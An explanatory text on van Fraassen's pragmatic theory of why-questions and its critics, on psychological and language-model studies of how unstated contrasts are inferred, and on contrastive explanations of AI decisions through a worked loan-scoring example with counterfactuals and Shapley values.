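A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". For it to be true, P must be true, the alternatives must be false and A must be true. A must also stand in the relation R to the topic and contrast class, or the reply is not a direct answer. Van Fraassen thinks the word "because" means only that A stands in this relation. If somebody asks him why he got up at seven, meaning what led up to it, he can answer "because the milkman's clatter woke me". If the question is about his motive, he can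 mention the clatter but would not say "because", since he had no particular reason to get up and did it from habit.

### Ranking the answers

Since a direct answer can be true and still be poor, van Fraassen adds three tests. The first is how probable the answer A is, given the background knowledge K. The engineer's colleagues know that the station lies in the earth's magnetic field, so their answer does well on this test.

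The second test is how strongly A favours the topic over its alternatives. Everybody already knows that the conductor warped, so no answer could make that more probable. They have to set this knowledge aside and ask what they would have expected from the rest of their information. The vertical part of the earth's magnetic field is about 0.00005 tesla, and multiplying it by the current and the conductor's length gives a sideways force of 100 newtons. This would accelerate the conductor at 200 metres per second squared, about twenty times the acceleration due to gravity, which makes warping much easier to expect.

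An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. Adapting van Fraassen's figures, suppose a thousand outcomes are possible and ten of them, including the actual one, each have a probability of 9.9%. Suppose an answer lowers the actual outcome's probability to 9% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999. Each alternative now has a probability below 0.1%, so the actual outcome is far more probable than any other, whereas before it was tied with nine. Changing an outcome's probability is not enough to explain it. If a gardener sprays a plant with a weedkiller that kills nine plants in ten, and the plant survives, the spraying affected its chances but does not explain why it is alive.

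The third test compares the answer with others, which may be more probable, favour the topic more, or make the first answer irrelevant. Van Fraassen illustrates irrelevance with a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men. "Janet is a woman" seems to help explain why the university rejected her. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. Once we know that Janet applied to study history, learning that she is a woman does not change our estimate of her chances, so her choice of department is the better answer. In the power station example, a colleague might say that conductors often warp in that region. If that is only because the field is strong there, his answer is likewise irrelevant once we know the field's strength.

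Van Fraassen is less confident in these tests than in the rest of the theory. He gives no formula for combining them, and he cannot say how people decide what to set aside in the second test, except that this choice also depends on context. But he thinks the definition of a why-question solves the two puzzles without the tests.

### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen's answer to the second puzzle is that people who ask why a flagpole is 100 feet high usually want a certain kind of factor, and the length of its shadow is not of that kind. If he is right, a different context should sometimes reverse the direction of explanation, which he calls a crucial test of his theory.

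Van Fraassen begins with a simpler case, adapted from Aristotle. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is impudent if the father wanted to hear that they were expecting visitors, but sensible if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit.

Van Fraassen then tells a story in which the narrator is having tea on the terrace of the Chevalier, an old French friend of his father's, as the shadow of a tower approaches them. The narrator asks, "Why must that tower have such a long shadow?" The Chevalier explains that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the place where an ancestor had greeted Marie Antoinette. She would have been 175 years old that year, so he made it 175 feet high. The height, together with the course of the sun and the laws of light, determines the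 length of the shadow.

That night a housemaid gives the narrator another account. She says the tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved to the point of madness. He had vowed that at every sunset the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he first told her of his love, and "that is why the tower had to be so high". The Chevalier had explained the length of the shadow by the height of the tower, and the housemaid's account reverses the direction of explanation.

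Salmon objects that the tower is as tall as it is because the Chevalier wanted a long shadow, and he wanted it before the tower existed. The shadow came afterwards, and Salmon does not accept that effects explain their causes, even when people act on purpose. If the Chevalier had miscalculated and the shadow had stopped short of the terrace, his wish would still explain the tower's height but the shadow's actual length would not, which supports Salmon's objection.

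Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), allows that the length of the shadow can be a useful answer. A full explanation of the tower's height would mention the builder's plans, how well he carried them out and the stability of the tower. Someone who knows that the Chevalier cared about the shadow can learn about his plans from its length. But van Fraassen has not explained why people reject, as an explanation, the deduction in the original puzzle, which used only the shadow, the sun's angle and the laws of light.

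Van Fraassen's own description of the story also weakens his conclusion. He treats both accounts as naming efficient causes, or things that bring something about, and says that the cause in the housemaid's account is what somebody wanted. If so, the housemaid has named a different cause, and the explanation still runs from cause to effect.

### Kitcher and Salmon's dilemma

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a more general objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987). They argued that van Fraassen must either let anything explain anything or admit that something besides context decides what can explain what. Their argument for the first half starts from his definition, which puts no limit on the relevance relation.

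1. Take any two truths, A and B. For example, let A be that Paris is the capital of France, and B that the conductor warped.
2. Let the contrast class X contain only B and its denial.
3. In logic, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. So there is a relation R that holds between A and this topic with this contrast class, and between nothing else: R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}.
4. The question ⟨B, X, R⟩ arises for anyone who knows that the conductor warped and has no information implying that Paris is not the capital of France.
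5. Its only direct answer is that the conductor warped because Paris is the capital of France.

This answer might be expected to do badly on van Fraassen's tests, since facts about Paris don't make warping any more likely. Kitcher and Salmon therefore give an example that they think passes all the tests. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, rather than on another day that year or not that year at all, and the relevance relation is astral influence. The answer truly describes the positions of the stars and planets at his birth, and astronomical records make that description practically certain. An ingenious astrologer who knows the date of death can devise a theory on which those positions made death on that date inevitable or very probable. No rival answer could then be more probable or favour the topic more. The example is weakest on the second test, because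 the answer does well only if people use the astrologer's theory to work out the probabilities. Salmon replies that a sincere believer in astrology would do so, and that van Fraassen seems to rely on people's personal probabilities.

The obvious remedy is to require that R be a genuine relevance relation. But then someone must say which relations are genuine, and Salmon shows that the old problems return. Logical deduction is not enough. If every member of a school board is bald and Horace is a member, it follows that Horace is bald, but his membership does not explain his baldness. Requiring a law of nature among the premises means distinguishing laws from accidental truths, and it would still allow the flagpole's shadow to explain its height. Requiring that the answer raise the probability of the topic means deciding which background knowledge to set aside. Salmon concludes that scientific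 explanations need objective relations, such as causes, laws or physical mechanisms. This is unwelcome to van Fraassen, because it would give good theories an objective merit beyond fitting what people can observe.

Kitcher and Salmon accept van Fraassen's treatment of rejected questions, and Salmon considers his account of the pragmatics of explanation the best so far. But they object that the theory describes how people ask for and give explanations, and still needs a separate account of what makes a factor relevant.

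### Replies to the dilemma

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, deny that van Fraassen leaves the relevance relation unlimited. They quote his book's statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science first limits the possible factors, and the asker's interests then select among them. Following the philosopher Alan Richardson, they argue that Kitcher and Salmon knew this sentence but applied it only to the ranking of answers. Everyone agrees that people today should reject the astrological question, so it is a mistake to ask how well an answer to it would score.

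They also argue that a limit set by science can come from within the context, because the theories people accept are part of it. In their example, Bill asks why only one person in a group developed lung cancer, and he wants an answer about smoking. Jane accepts a medical theory on which smoking matters, so she answers that this person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick believes that smoking has nothing to do with it. He may reject the question if he has a scientific theory to support him, but not if he has only the word of his tarot reader. In that case, the most he can say is that he doesn't know the answer.

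Salmon hoped to add objective relevance by borrowing Peter Railton's idea of an ideal explanatory text, a complete account that any actual explanation gives part of. Lloyd and Anderson reply that people can find out what such a text contains only by consulting their best current theories. They conclude that adding it would not change which questions people reject, which explanations they give or how they rank them.

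Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, denies the same premise about unlimited relevance, and adds that nobody can list the genuine relevance relations before there is a context. He concedes that van Fraassen did not solve the flagpole puzzle as it arose for Hempel, but argues that he did not have to, because van Fraassen had reinterpreted it as a puzzle about contexts. Cani also denies that a pragmatic theory rules out objective truths about hidden causes. Rutherford's explanation of how atoms scatter alpha particles succeeded partly because physicists already expected the answer to lie in the structure of matter, but it could still be a true description of atoms.

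These replies handle the Kennedy example better than the Paris example. If astral influence means that the stars really affected Kennedy's death, accepted science implies that no truth stands in that relation to it. The question then fails van Fraassen's third presupposition, and people should reject it. Cani instead argues that the question cannot arise because our background knowledge (K) contains no astrological theory. But by van Fraassen's definition, a question can arise even if K contains no theory that would answer it, as long as K does not imply that there is no answer.

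The relation between Paris and the conductor is harder to exclude, because it is only a set of ordered pairs and nothing in physics implies that the set does not exist. To exclude it, defenders have to make the sentence about scientific relevance part of the definition of a why-question. Salmon had quoted that sentence too, and complained that the formal theory contained nothing like it. This repair is reasonable and plainly what van Fraassen intended, but it does not solve the flagpole puzzle, because height and shadow appear in the same equation. To solve that, accepted science would also have to include the claim that shadows depend on poles and not the other way round. Van Fraassen writes only that the factors must be objectively relevant "in certain special ways".

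The repair also makes explanation depend on what a community accepts. Cani is willing to allow astrological explanations where people accept astrology as science. Van Fraassen likewise thinks it correct to say that Newton explained the tides, although Newton's theory is false. A critic will object that a community of astrologers would be wrong about why Kennedy died. Lloyd and Anderson can reply that such a community has only its own theories to go by. This reply is a good account of how its members should behave, but it does not show that their explanation is correct. Lloyd and Anderson accept that a realist may want more than an account of explanatory practice, and they think the dispute over realism must be settled on other grounds.

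### Achinstein's complaint

The philosopher Peter Achinstein makes the opposite criticism, that the theory is not truly pragmatic. The definition of a direct answer gives this charge some force, because once P, X and R are specified, whether A is a direct answer no longer depends on who is speaking or listening. Context determines which question the words express, much as it determines whom "I" refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* notes that "pragmatic" can mean useful for a practical goal, or dependent on the psychology and circumstances of the people involved. Hempel's model is pragmatic in the first sense because it ties explanation to prediction, so only the second sense distinguishes van Fraassen's theory from Hempel's.

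In Achinstein's own theory, explaining is an act that a speaker performs with a certain intention. A doctor who says of John's headache that he drank too much last night is explaining it, but John's wife is not if she says the same words to criticize him. Whether an explanation is good also depends on the audience, because it should give them a kind of understanding that they lack, want and would benefit from.

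The charge is fair to van Fraassen's account of direct answers but less fair to his ranking of answers, because two groups with different background knowledge can rank the same answers to the same question differently. Salmon's objection also applies to Achinstein's alternative. Suppose Nero fiddled because he was happy. On Achinstein's account, someone understands why Nero fiddled if they know that this is the correct answer. But Salmon wants to know what connects Nero's happiness to the fiddling and does not connect, say, Caesar's assassination to it, and he thinks neither theory contains the answer.

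### Selecting causes or making explanations

Van Fraassen's arguments bear on two theses that are easy to confuse. According to the selection thesis, the causal facts are the same whatever anyone asks, and the question determines which of them answer it. According to the constitution thesis, the question helps make a fact explanatory, so a change in the questioner's interests could make something with no causal bearing on an event explain it.

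Van Fraassen's examples of people with different interests support selection. In one, borrowed from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, someone dies in a car crash. A doctor cites multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake and a town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. Van Fraassen points out that these people differ in what they hold fixed as well as in what interests them. The planner holds the state of the car fixed and considers what would have happened with lower shrubs, while the carriage-builder does the reverse. Each still names something that really contributed to the death. The paresis cases also support selection, since they show that a real cause can fail to answer a question with a particular foil.

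The tower story supports only the claim that context selects which cause to cite, because the Chevalier's wish was a cause of the tower's height whether or not the narrator asked about it. Van Fraassen wanted the story to show that context can also reverse the direction of explanation.

Questions about function are better evidence for constitution. Blood circulation brings oxygen to the tissues, and for someone who asks about function, this effect seems to explain the circulation. A defender of selection can reply that animals have circulating blood because it brought oxygen to their ancestors' tissues and helped them survive. The answer would then point to earlier causes, as the length of the shadow pointed to the Chevalier's plans. This reply is plausible for circulation, but it would have to work for every acceptable answer about function.

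Van Fraassen also argues for constitution by imagining an omniscient being with no particular interests. It would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but no such question would ever occur to it. Van Fraassen concludes that it would have no explanations, because information is not an explanation in itself, just as nobody is a neighbour except in relation to someone else. The comparison fits selection at least as well. Once we have named two people, their addresses settle whether they are neighbours. Similarly, once someone has specified the topic, the contrast class and a genuine relevance relation, the facts can settle whether A is an answer.

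Kitcher and Salmon's example about Paris counts against the unlimited form of constitution, in which a question can make anything relevant. Lloyd and Anderson's reply avoids this problem by having the asker choose only among possible factors drawn from accepted science. This is the selection thesis, except that the list of factors comes from what a community accepts and so may contain mistakes.

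## How people and language models infer an unstated contrast

Van Fraassen thought that listeners work out the contrast class from the context, but he did not explain how. A listener who picks the wrong foil will answer a different question from the one asked, as Sutton did. The wording of the question sometimes helps, but otherwise listeners can rely only on what they know about the situation.

### Clues in the wording

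In speech, people can mark the foil by stressing a word. "Why did *Sally* open the window?" asks why Sally, rather than someone else, opened it. "Why did Sally open the *window*?" suggests that she might have opened something else, such as the door. Stress can also change the meaning of a statement. The linguist Krifka mentions the escalator sign "Dogs must be carried", which, with the stress on "dogs", would mean that everyone on the escalator must carry a dog.

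A speaker can also add words that point to the foil. People asked why a roommate chose chemistry tend to mention something about the roommate, but when asked why they chose it themselves, they tend to mention something about chemistry. Psychologists had treated this as a bias in how people see themselves and others. Hilton reports a 1989 study in which Ann McGill suggested that the question about the roommate makes people compare the roommate with other students, while the question about themselves makes them compare chemistry with other subjects. When McGill asked "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?", the difference became much smaller. Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, comment that people in such studies are in effect answering different questions. If so, at least part of the supposed bias was a correct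 response to an unstated foil.

Even very small words can affect which contrast people infer. "A few MPs went to the party" and "few MPs went to the party" can describe the same number of MPs. But Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford found in 1987 that people who continued the first sentence with "because" gave reasons for going, such as that the MPs were still in town, while people who continued the second gave reasons for staying away, such as that the party was boring. "Occasionally" and "seldom" differed in the same way. According to *Complement set focus after positive quantifiers* (Poirier, Upadhyay and Klin, 2025), "few" conveys that the number was lower than expected, so it suggests a foil in which more MPs went.

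The verb in a question may also help listeners infer the contrast. Hilton cites a 1983 study by Brown and Fish, who suggested that people differ more in how helpful they are than in how much help they attract, but differ more in how likeable they are than in how readily they like others. If so, "Why did Ann help Bob?" invites a comparison between Ann and other people, while "Why does Ann like Bob?" invites one between Bob and other people. The related adjectives fitted this pattern for over 90% of the verbs in their sample. For example, "helpful" describes the person who helps, while "likeable" describes the person who is liked.

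Without such clues, people may compare what happened with the normal case, as Hilton suggested. He cites studies in which people read about an accident and imagined how it might not have happened. They often wished the victim had taken his normal route home if he had taken an unusual one, but were less likely to wish he had gone another way if he had taken his normal route. But "the normal case" is often too vague to identify a foil. If Sally opens a window on a hot day, the normal case could be that she leaves it shut, that somebody else opens it or that she switches on the air conditioning.

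### Why did Sally open the window?

Besch and Gerstenberg tested three ideas about how listeners choose among such alternatives. The first is that listeners pick what they would have expected beforehand. This is plausible because, as Miller notes, people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and the foil is what they had expected. The second is that listeners pick the alternative most similar to what happened. The third, which Besch and Gerstenberg call hindsight expectation, is that listeners pick what they think could have happened instead, now that they know what did happen.

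The study used five short scenarios, each in three versions, and had 200 participants in the United States. In one scenario, Sally opens a window. The versions differ in whether Sally or only Frank wants cooler air, whether the window or the air conditioning would work better, and whether it is hotter inside or outside. Each participant was in one of four groups and read all 15 versions.

| Group | People | What they had to decide |
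|---|---|---|
| Foil | 51 | What did someone who asked "Why did Sally open the window?" mean? |
| Prior expectation | 49 | What could happen next? (They did not know that Sally would open the window.) |
| Closeness | 48 | Which alternative is closest to what happened? |
| Hindsight | 52 | What could have happened instead? |

The foil group chose between "instead of Frank", "instead of not opening it" and "instead of turning on the air conditioning". The other groups chose between the three corresponding events.

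Besch and Gerstenberg then compared the groups' percentages for each of the 45 options. The share of people who chose an option as the foil correlated at .58 with the share who expected it beforehand, .62 with the share who found it closest to the event, and .82 with the share who thought it could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices, and adding the other two judgments raised this only to 72%.

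The three kinds of judgment are hard to separate because they also correlate with each other. The correlation between prior expectation and hindsight is .86. But a second analysis, which tested how well each kind of judgment predicted individual choices, also favoured hindsight. Compared with treating the three options as equally likely, predictions from hindsight were much better, predictions from closeness were somewhat better, and predictions from prior expectation were worse.

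Hindsight can differ from prior expectation because the event itself is evidence. In one version, only Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. At first, a reader might expect Frank to act, or expect Sally to leave the window alone. Once Sally has opened it, the reader can guess that she was hot too, or that she wanted to do Frank a favour. It then makes more sense to ask why she didn't use the air conditioning instead, which Besch and Gerstenberg think becomes the most likely foil. The asker's surprise may come from an earlier expectation, but the listener uses what happened to work out what that expectation was.

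The study's design may partly explain this result, though. "What could have happened instead?" is close to asking for a foil directly, and the foil group's options all contained the word "instead", so we would expect the two groups to largely agree. The options also overlap. If Frank opens the window or Sally turns on the air conditioning, Sally presumably does not open the window. "Sally does not open the window" is therefore a safe prediction about what will happen next, but not necessarily a good guess about what someone meant. This could be one reason prior expectation did badly.

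There was also no real questioner, so nobody could check whether the participants had found the right foil. The participants had to assume that the questioner knew everything they did. Outside the laboratory, people often ask why something happened because they know less than the person they are asking, who then has to work out what the questioner could have expected. Besch and Gerstenberg plan to vary what the questioner knows in later work, and they would also like people to suggest their own foils instead of choosing from a list. They point out that participants who only read a question cannot hear which word the speaker stresses.

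### The same questions for language models

In a second experiment, Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same scenarios to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They asked each model each question 50 times and allowed only a single letter as the answer. The table shows how often each model's most common choice of foil matched the most common human choice. It also compares the model's overall choices with the human ones using cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of percentages predicts another. The last column shows how much of the variation in foil choices the hindsight judgments accounted for.

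| | Matches out of 15 | Distance from human choices | Variation accounted for by hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 1.65 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 2.10 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 2.63 | 3% |
| People | – | 0.86 (one half of the group against the other) | 67% |

Random choices would match about five times out of 15, so the two small models did little or no better than chance, while Llama and GPT-5.2 did much better. Measured by distance, all four did worse than giving each option a third of the answers, which would produce a distance of 1.10. But this measure heavily penalizes a model that keeps giving the same answer. Suppose 70% of people choose one foil and a model chooses it all 50 times. With the correction that Besch and Gerstenberg use for options a model never picks, its distance would be at least 1.4, although it agrees with the majority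 every time. The distances therefore show that the models' answers do not vary as people's do, but not necessarily that the models usually misunderstand the question.

Besch and Gerstenberg also asked whether each model's own judgments about what could have happened instead predicted the foils it chose. These judgments predicted the foils to some extent for Llama and GPT-5.2, though much less well than for people. But none of the three kinds of judgment predicted any model's individual answers better than treating the options as equally likely. They conclude that the models' choices of foil can look like human hindsight without being based on it, and that the models are following likely sequences of words.

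The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Repeated answers are a problem for the analysis of individual answers, as they are for the distances. Every language model produces its answers from word probabilities, so their use alone cannot show whether a model took the asker's expectations into account. A single-letter answer doesn't show how the model reached it, so Besch and Gerstenberg suggest having models write out their reasoning in future tests.

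These results may not hold for the stronger models released since. A related test, *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), also used models that are no longer the newest. It covers questions that people use to hint at something. For example, a timid guest asks a host sitting beside an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The model has to choose from five possible meanings, and the right one is "Please close the window." On the 400 hardest items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, GPT-5 scored 62%, and people averaged 88%. Writing a justification before answering made little difference for most models.

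The gap between people and models comes partly from how Arai and Ren chose the items. They kept only those on which at least four out of five people agreed, which favours a high human score. They then picked the hard ones partly because models had agreed less with people on them. The mistakes still show that models often read too much into a situation. In one item, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with heavy groceries and asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model took it to mean that the younger sibling clearly could not cope. A model that misread a why-question in this way could take a customer's request for information as a complaint and answer by defending the decision.

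### Background and purpose

Listeners also have to infer what kind of answer the asker wants, which van Fraassen calls the relevance relation. Chin-Parker and Bradner (2010), in *Background shifts affect explanatory style*, had people explain a sequence of events and varied the background conditions. This changed how often people gave mechanistic explanations, which cite what brought something about, and teleological ones, which cite its purpose or function. The result fits van Fraassen's theory. But Vasilyeva and colleagues point out that the new background also gave participants new information. That information may have changed their explanations without changing how they understood the question.

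Vasilyeva and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the facts and the question the same. Their 412 participants read about invented organisms and objects, such as the glenta, a microorganism that rises to the surface of the ocean during the day. Light-seeking receptors make it rise, and rising helps it replenish its oxygen. Participants rated explanations of why it rises from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). Some knew that they would next use information about another organism's internal workings to predict whether it did the same, while others knew that they would use information about its needs.

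| Average rating | Next task concerns causes | Next task concerns functions |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic explanation ("its receptors make it rise") | 7.44 | 6.64 |
| Teleological explanation ("rising helps it replenish oxygen") | 6.57 | 7.49 |

People gave higher ratings to the kind of explanation that would help with their next task. This supports the claim that a person's purpose affects how good an explanation seems, even when the question and facts stay the same. But both kinds scored well whatever the next task was, while circular explanations averaged about 2, so the result does not support the stronger claim that purpose decides whether a reply explains anything at all.

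### Guess, ask or state

Designers of systems that explain their decisions have to choose what the system should do when a user doesn't state the foil. Suppose a loan applicant types, "Why did you refuse my loan?" She may want to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her but approved her brother, or why it refused her this year but approved her last year. Because the question is typed, it has no stress or tone of voice to show which she means.

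The system could guess which contrast the user has in mind. Krzysztof Gajos and his colleagues have built a framework that predicts what a person would probably have chosen in the same task and explains how the AI's choice differs. This requires no effort from the user and suits tasks in which people's choices are easy to predict. Guessing is riskier for the loan applicant, because the bank may know nothing about her brother. People often disagree about the foil even when they know the whole situation and have only three options. A typical split of about 65%, 25% and 10% would produce the distance of 0.86 that Besch and Gerstenberg found between one half of their participants and the other. If people asking real questions vary as much, a system that always chooses the most popular foil will often be wrong.

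Asking the user would avoid many of these mistakes. Jung, Mun and colleagues write in *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?* that language models ask too few questions, which often leads to misunderstandings. But questions take up the user's time, and some users have no definite foil in mind until they see a list of options. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that users of chatbots may need to state the foil themselves. An engineer could learn to do this, but a loan applicant may not realize that her question is ambiguous.

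The system can also state the foil in its answer: "We refused your application this year, although we approved one last year, because your debts have doubled." If she was really asking about her brother, she can see that the bank has answered a different question and ask again, which "Because of your debts" would not have let her do. Stating the foil doesn't make the guess more accurate, but it adds only a few words and makes a wrong guess easy to notice. The system should therefore state the foil whenever it has guessed, and ask first only when two foils are about equally likely and need different answers. If her debts explain both why the bank refused her this year but not last year and why it refused her but not her brother, the system can give one answer without asking which she meant.

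## Contrastive explanations of classifiers and planners

Even when a bank knows which foil a loan applicant has in mind, it still has to find an answer that fits. Computer scientists have written programs that find such answers for classifiers and for planners, which choose a series of actions to reach a goal. Much of this work follows advice that Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew from more than 250 publications in philosophy and the social sciences. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) credits this survey, which was published in a journal in 2019, with making AI researchers aware of that literature.

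Miller complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although experts are poor judges of what helps a layperson. He wrote that people ask contrastive questions, expect one or two causes rather than all of them, find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and explain things as part of a conversation. Hilton and Lipton had said much of this decades earlier.

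Some programs could already answer questions such as "why didn't you do something else?" Miller objected that most of them explained the fact and the foil separately and in full, leaving the user to find the difference. In his example, a program labels pictures of small animals by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it only needs to mention the six legs, while a full explanation of the label would also have to cover the eyes, wings and stinger.

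### Structural causal models

Miller turned this advice into definitions in *Contrastive Explanation*, using structural causal models. A structural causal model is a list of variables with an equation for each variable that depends on others. Each equation works in one direction. A model of a flagpole has an equation that calculates the length of the shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun, but none that calculates the height from the shadow. To find out what would have happened if one variable had been different, we give it a new value, keep the other equations unchanged and recalculate everything that depends on it. The model therefore includes the direction of explanation that troubled Hempel and van Fraassen, and whoever writes the model must specify it correctly.

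A simple loan program needs only two equations:

score = 0.5 × income + 2 × years in job − debt

decision = approve if the score is at least 20, otherwise refuse

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds. The applicant earns £40,000, has been in her job for two years and owes £12,000. Her score is 20 + 4 − 12 = 12, so the bank refuses her.

Miller distinguishes two types of contrastive question. A counterfactual question, such as "Why did the bank refuse her rather than approve her?", compares what happened with something that did not. A bi-factual question, such as "Why did the bank refuse her but approve her neighbour?", compares two things that happened. The neighbour also earns £40,000 and has been in his job for two years, but he owes only £3,000, so he scores 21.

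For both types, Miller's answer is a pair of values for the same variable or variables. One value helped to cause the fact, and the other helped to cause the foil, or would have. Lipton's difference condition requires the two values to differ. For the neighbour, the pair is a debt of 12 and a debt of 3. Income helped to cause both decisions, but it is not part of the answer because it is the same in both.

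In a bi-factual question, the two cases may differ in their equations as well as their inputs. Suppose another bank uses the same score but approves anyone with at least 10. It would approve this applicant with the same income, job and debt, so the difference in cut-offs explains why one bank refused her and the other did not. A program that compares only the inputs would find no difference.

### Counterfactual explanations

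A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the inputs that would have changed the output. The applicant needed eight more points, so the bank would have approved her if she had earned £56,000, owed £4,000, or been in her job for six years. All three statements are true and answer the same question.

To choose among such statements, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes that an ideal explanation changes the inputs as little as possible. If x stands for the applicant's inputs and x′ for the changed ones, the program has to

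minimize distance(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ 20

The difficulty is in measuring the distance. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features are rarely comparable, because they are on different numerical scales. The loan shows how much this matters:

| Way of measuring the change | Income to 56 | Debt to 4 | Job to 6 years | Nearest |
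|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 16 | 8 | 4 | Job |
| Percentage of her present value | 40% | 67% | 200% | Income |
| Compared with how much applicants usually vary (10 for income, 10 for debt, 2 for years) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2 | Debt |

Counting her time in the job in months instead of years would also change the first row, because four years would become 48 months and debt would then be nearest. The bank's program gives no reason to prefer one measure over another.

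A program may also change several inputs at once. If it minimizes the straight-line distance in raw numbers, it will report that the bank would have approved her with £762 more income, £1,524 less debt and about three more years in the job. This explanation is true, but hardly anyone would find it useful, so a designer may prefer a search that changes as few inputs as possible.

As Lipton would expect, "why refused rather than approved?" has no single answer. Comparing the applicant with the neighbour rules out most of the possible answers, because his income and job are already fixed. For applicants who have nobody to compare themselves with, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends giving several varied counterfactuals, because these will often be more informative than the nearest one alone. A woman who can pay off a debt but can't get a pay rise can then choose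 one she can act on.

The distance measure plays much the same role as van Fraassen's relevance relation, since it determines which kind of answer counts once the fact and the foil are fixed. But it does not affect which changes would have led to approval. An income of £50,000 gives her a score of 17, so she would still be rejected whichever distance measure was used.

A related kind of explanation cites pertinent negatives, which are absent features that would have changed the classification if present. If a program reads a handwritten digit as a 3, the blank spaces on its left are pertinent negatives, because strokes there would have made it an 8. Countless other things are also missing from the picture, but as with Clover's sour milk, the foil determines which absences are relevant. The blank spaces help explain why the digit is a 3 rather than an 8, but not why it is a 3 rather than a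 7.

### Changing an input and changing the world

A counterfactual explanation describes how the bank's program would respond to different inputs, but an applicant may not be able to change one input without affecting another. The program treats income and years in the job as separate numbers, so an engineer can raise one without changing the other. Suppose the applicant reads that £56,000 would have been enough and finds a new job at that salary. Her years in the job fall to zero, her score is 28 + 0 − 12 = 16, and the bank refuses her again. In a new job she would need £64,000.

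The statement about £56,000 was true, but she took it as advice. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests calculating changes in income together with changes in career, so that the explanation describes a situation that could really arise. But its definition requires no knowledge of causal relationships in the world. This makes the method easy to apply, since the bank needs only its own program, but it also means the method alone gives no warning about changing jobs. To give one, the bank would need a second causal model, with equations for how a career move affects both income and tenure.

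An input can also change without any change in what it is meant to measure. If the applicant moves £8,000 of her debt to a relative who keeps no records, the program's figure for her debt will fall to £4,000 and it will approve her, although she owes as much as before.

Miller makes a similar distinction between causing a decision and causing the fact that the decision is about. An animal's six legs cause the program to label it a beetle, but they don't make it one. Similarly, the bank may use a score to predict who will fail to repay, and the applicant may ask why she is a bad risk. Her short time in the job lowers her score, but it may be only a sign of something else that makes people fail to repay. The program's equations can explain why the bank refused her, but not why she would default. A letter that moves from explaining the refusal to explaining the default changes the fact being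 explained as well as the foil.

### Shapley values and their hidden foil

Many tools produce a feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. One popular way to calculate the scores comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

To apply his method, a program needs a reference, which is the input or population it compares the case with. It begins with the reference's inputs and replaces them one at a time with the applicant's, noting how much the output changes at each step. It does this in every possible order, of which there are six for three inputs. The Shapley value of an input is the average change that its replacement makes. When the output is a simple weighted sum, the order makes no difference, and

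Shapley value = weight × (applicant's value − reference's value)

Suppose the average applicant earns £50,000, has been in the same job for six years and owes £10,000, which gives a score of 27. Our applicant scores 15 points fewer. Her income accounts for 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5 of this, her time in the job for 2 × (2 − 6) = −8, and her debt for −(12 − 10) = −2. Her short time in the job therefore comes first. Other references give other results:

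| Reference (income, years, debt) | Reference's score | Income | Years in job | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (50, 6, 10) | 27 | −5 | −8 | −2 |
| Approved neighbour (40, 2, 3) | 21 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| The same applicant last year (60, 1, 12) | 20 | −10 | +2 | 0 |
| Average refused applicant (44, 1, 16) | 8 | −2 | +2 | +4 |

The reference acts as a foil, though the user may never see it. If the reference is the average applicant, the table shows why she scored 12 rather than 27. If it is her application from last year, which the bank approved, the table shows that her score has since fallen by eight points because her income dropped by £20,000 and another year in the job offset only a little of the effect.

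The last row shows how a hidden foil can mislead. The applicant owes less than is usual among the people the bank refuses, so compared with them, her debt counts in her favour. A chart that used refused applicants as the reference without stating it would be correct, but an applicant who wanted to know why the bank had refused her would conclude that paying off her debts was pointless.

The result also depends on whether the output is the score or the decision. Suppose we count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and compare her with the average applicant again. Giving the average applicant both her income and her debt lowers the score from 27 to 20, which is still an approval. Giving the average applicant only her time in the job lowers it to 19, which is a refusal. In all six orders, the decision changes when the program replaces the years in the job, so that input gets the whole −1, and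 income and debt get 0.

With some references, features share the credit for the decision. A colleague who earns £56,000, has been in the job for six years and owes £12,000 scores 28. Replacing either the income or the years lowers the score to 20, and only replacing both leads to a refusal. Whichever is replaced second changes the decision, so each gets −½ when we average over the two orders.

### When methods disagree

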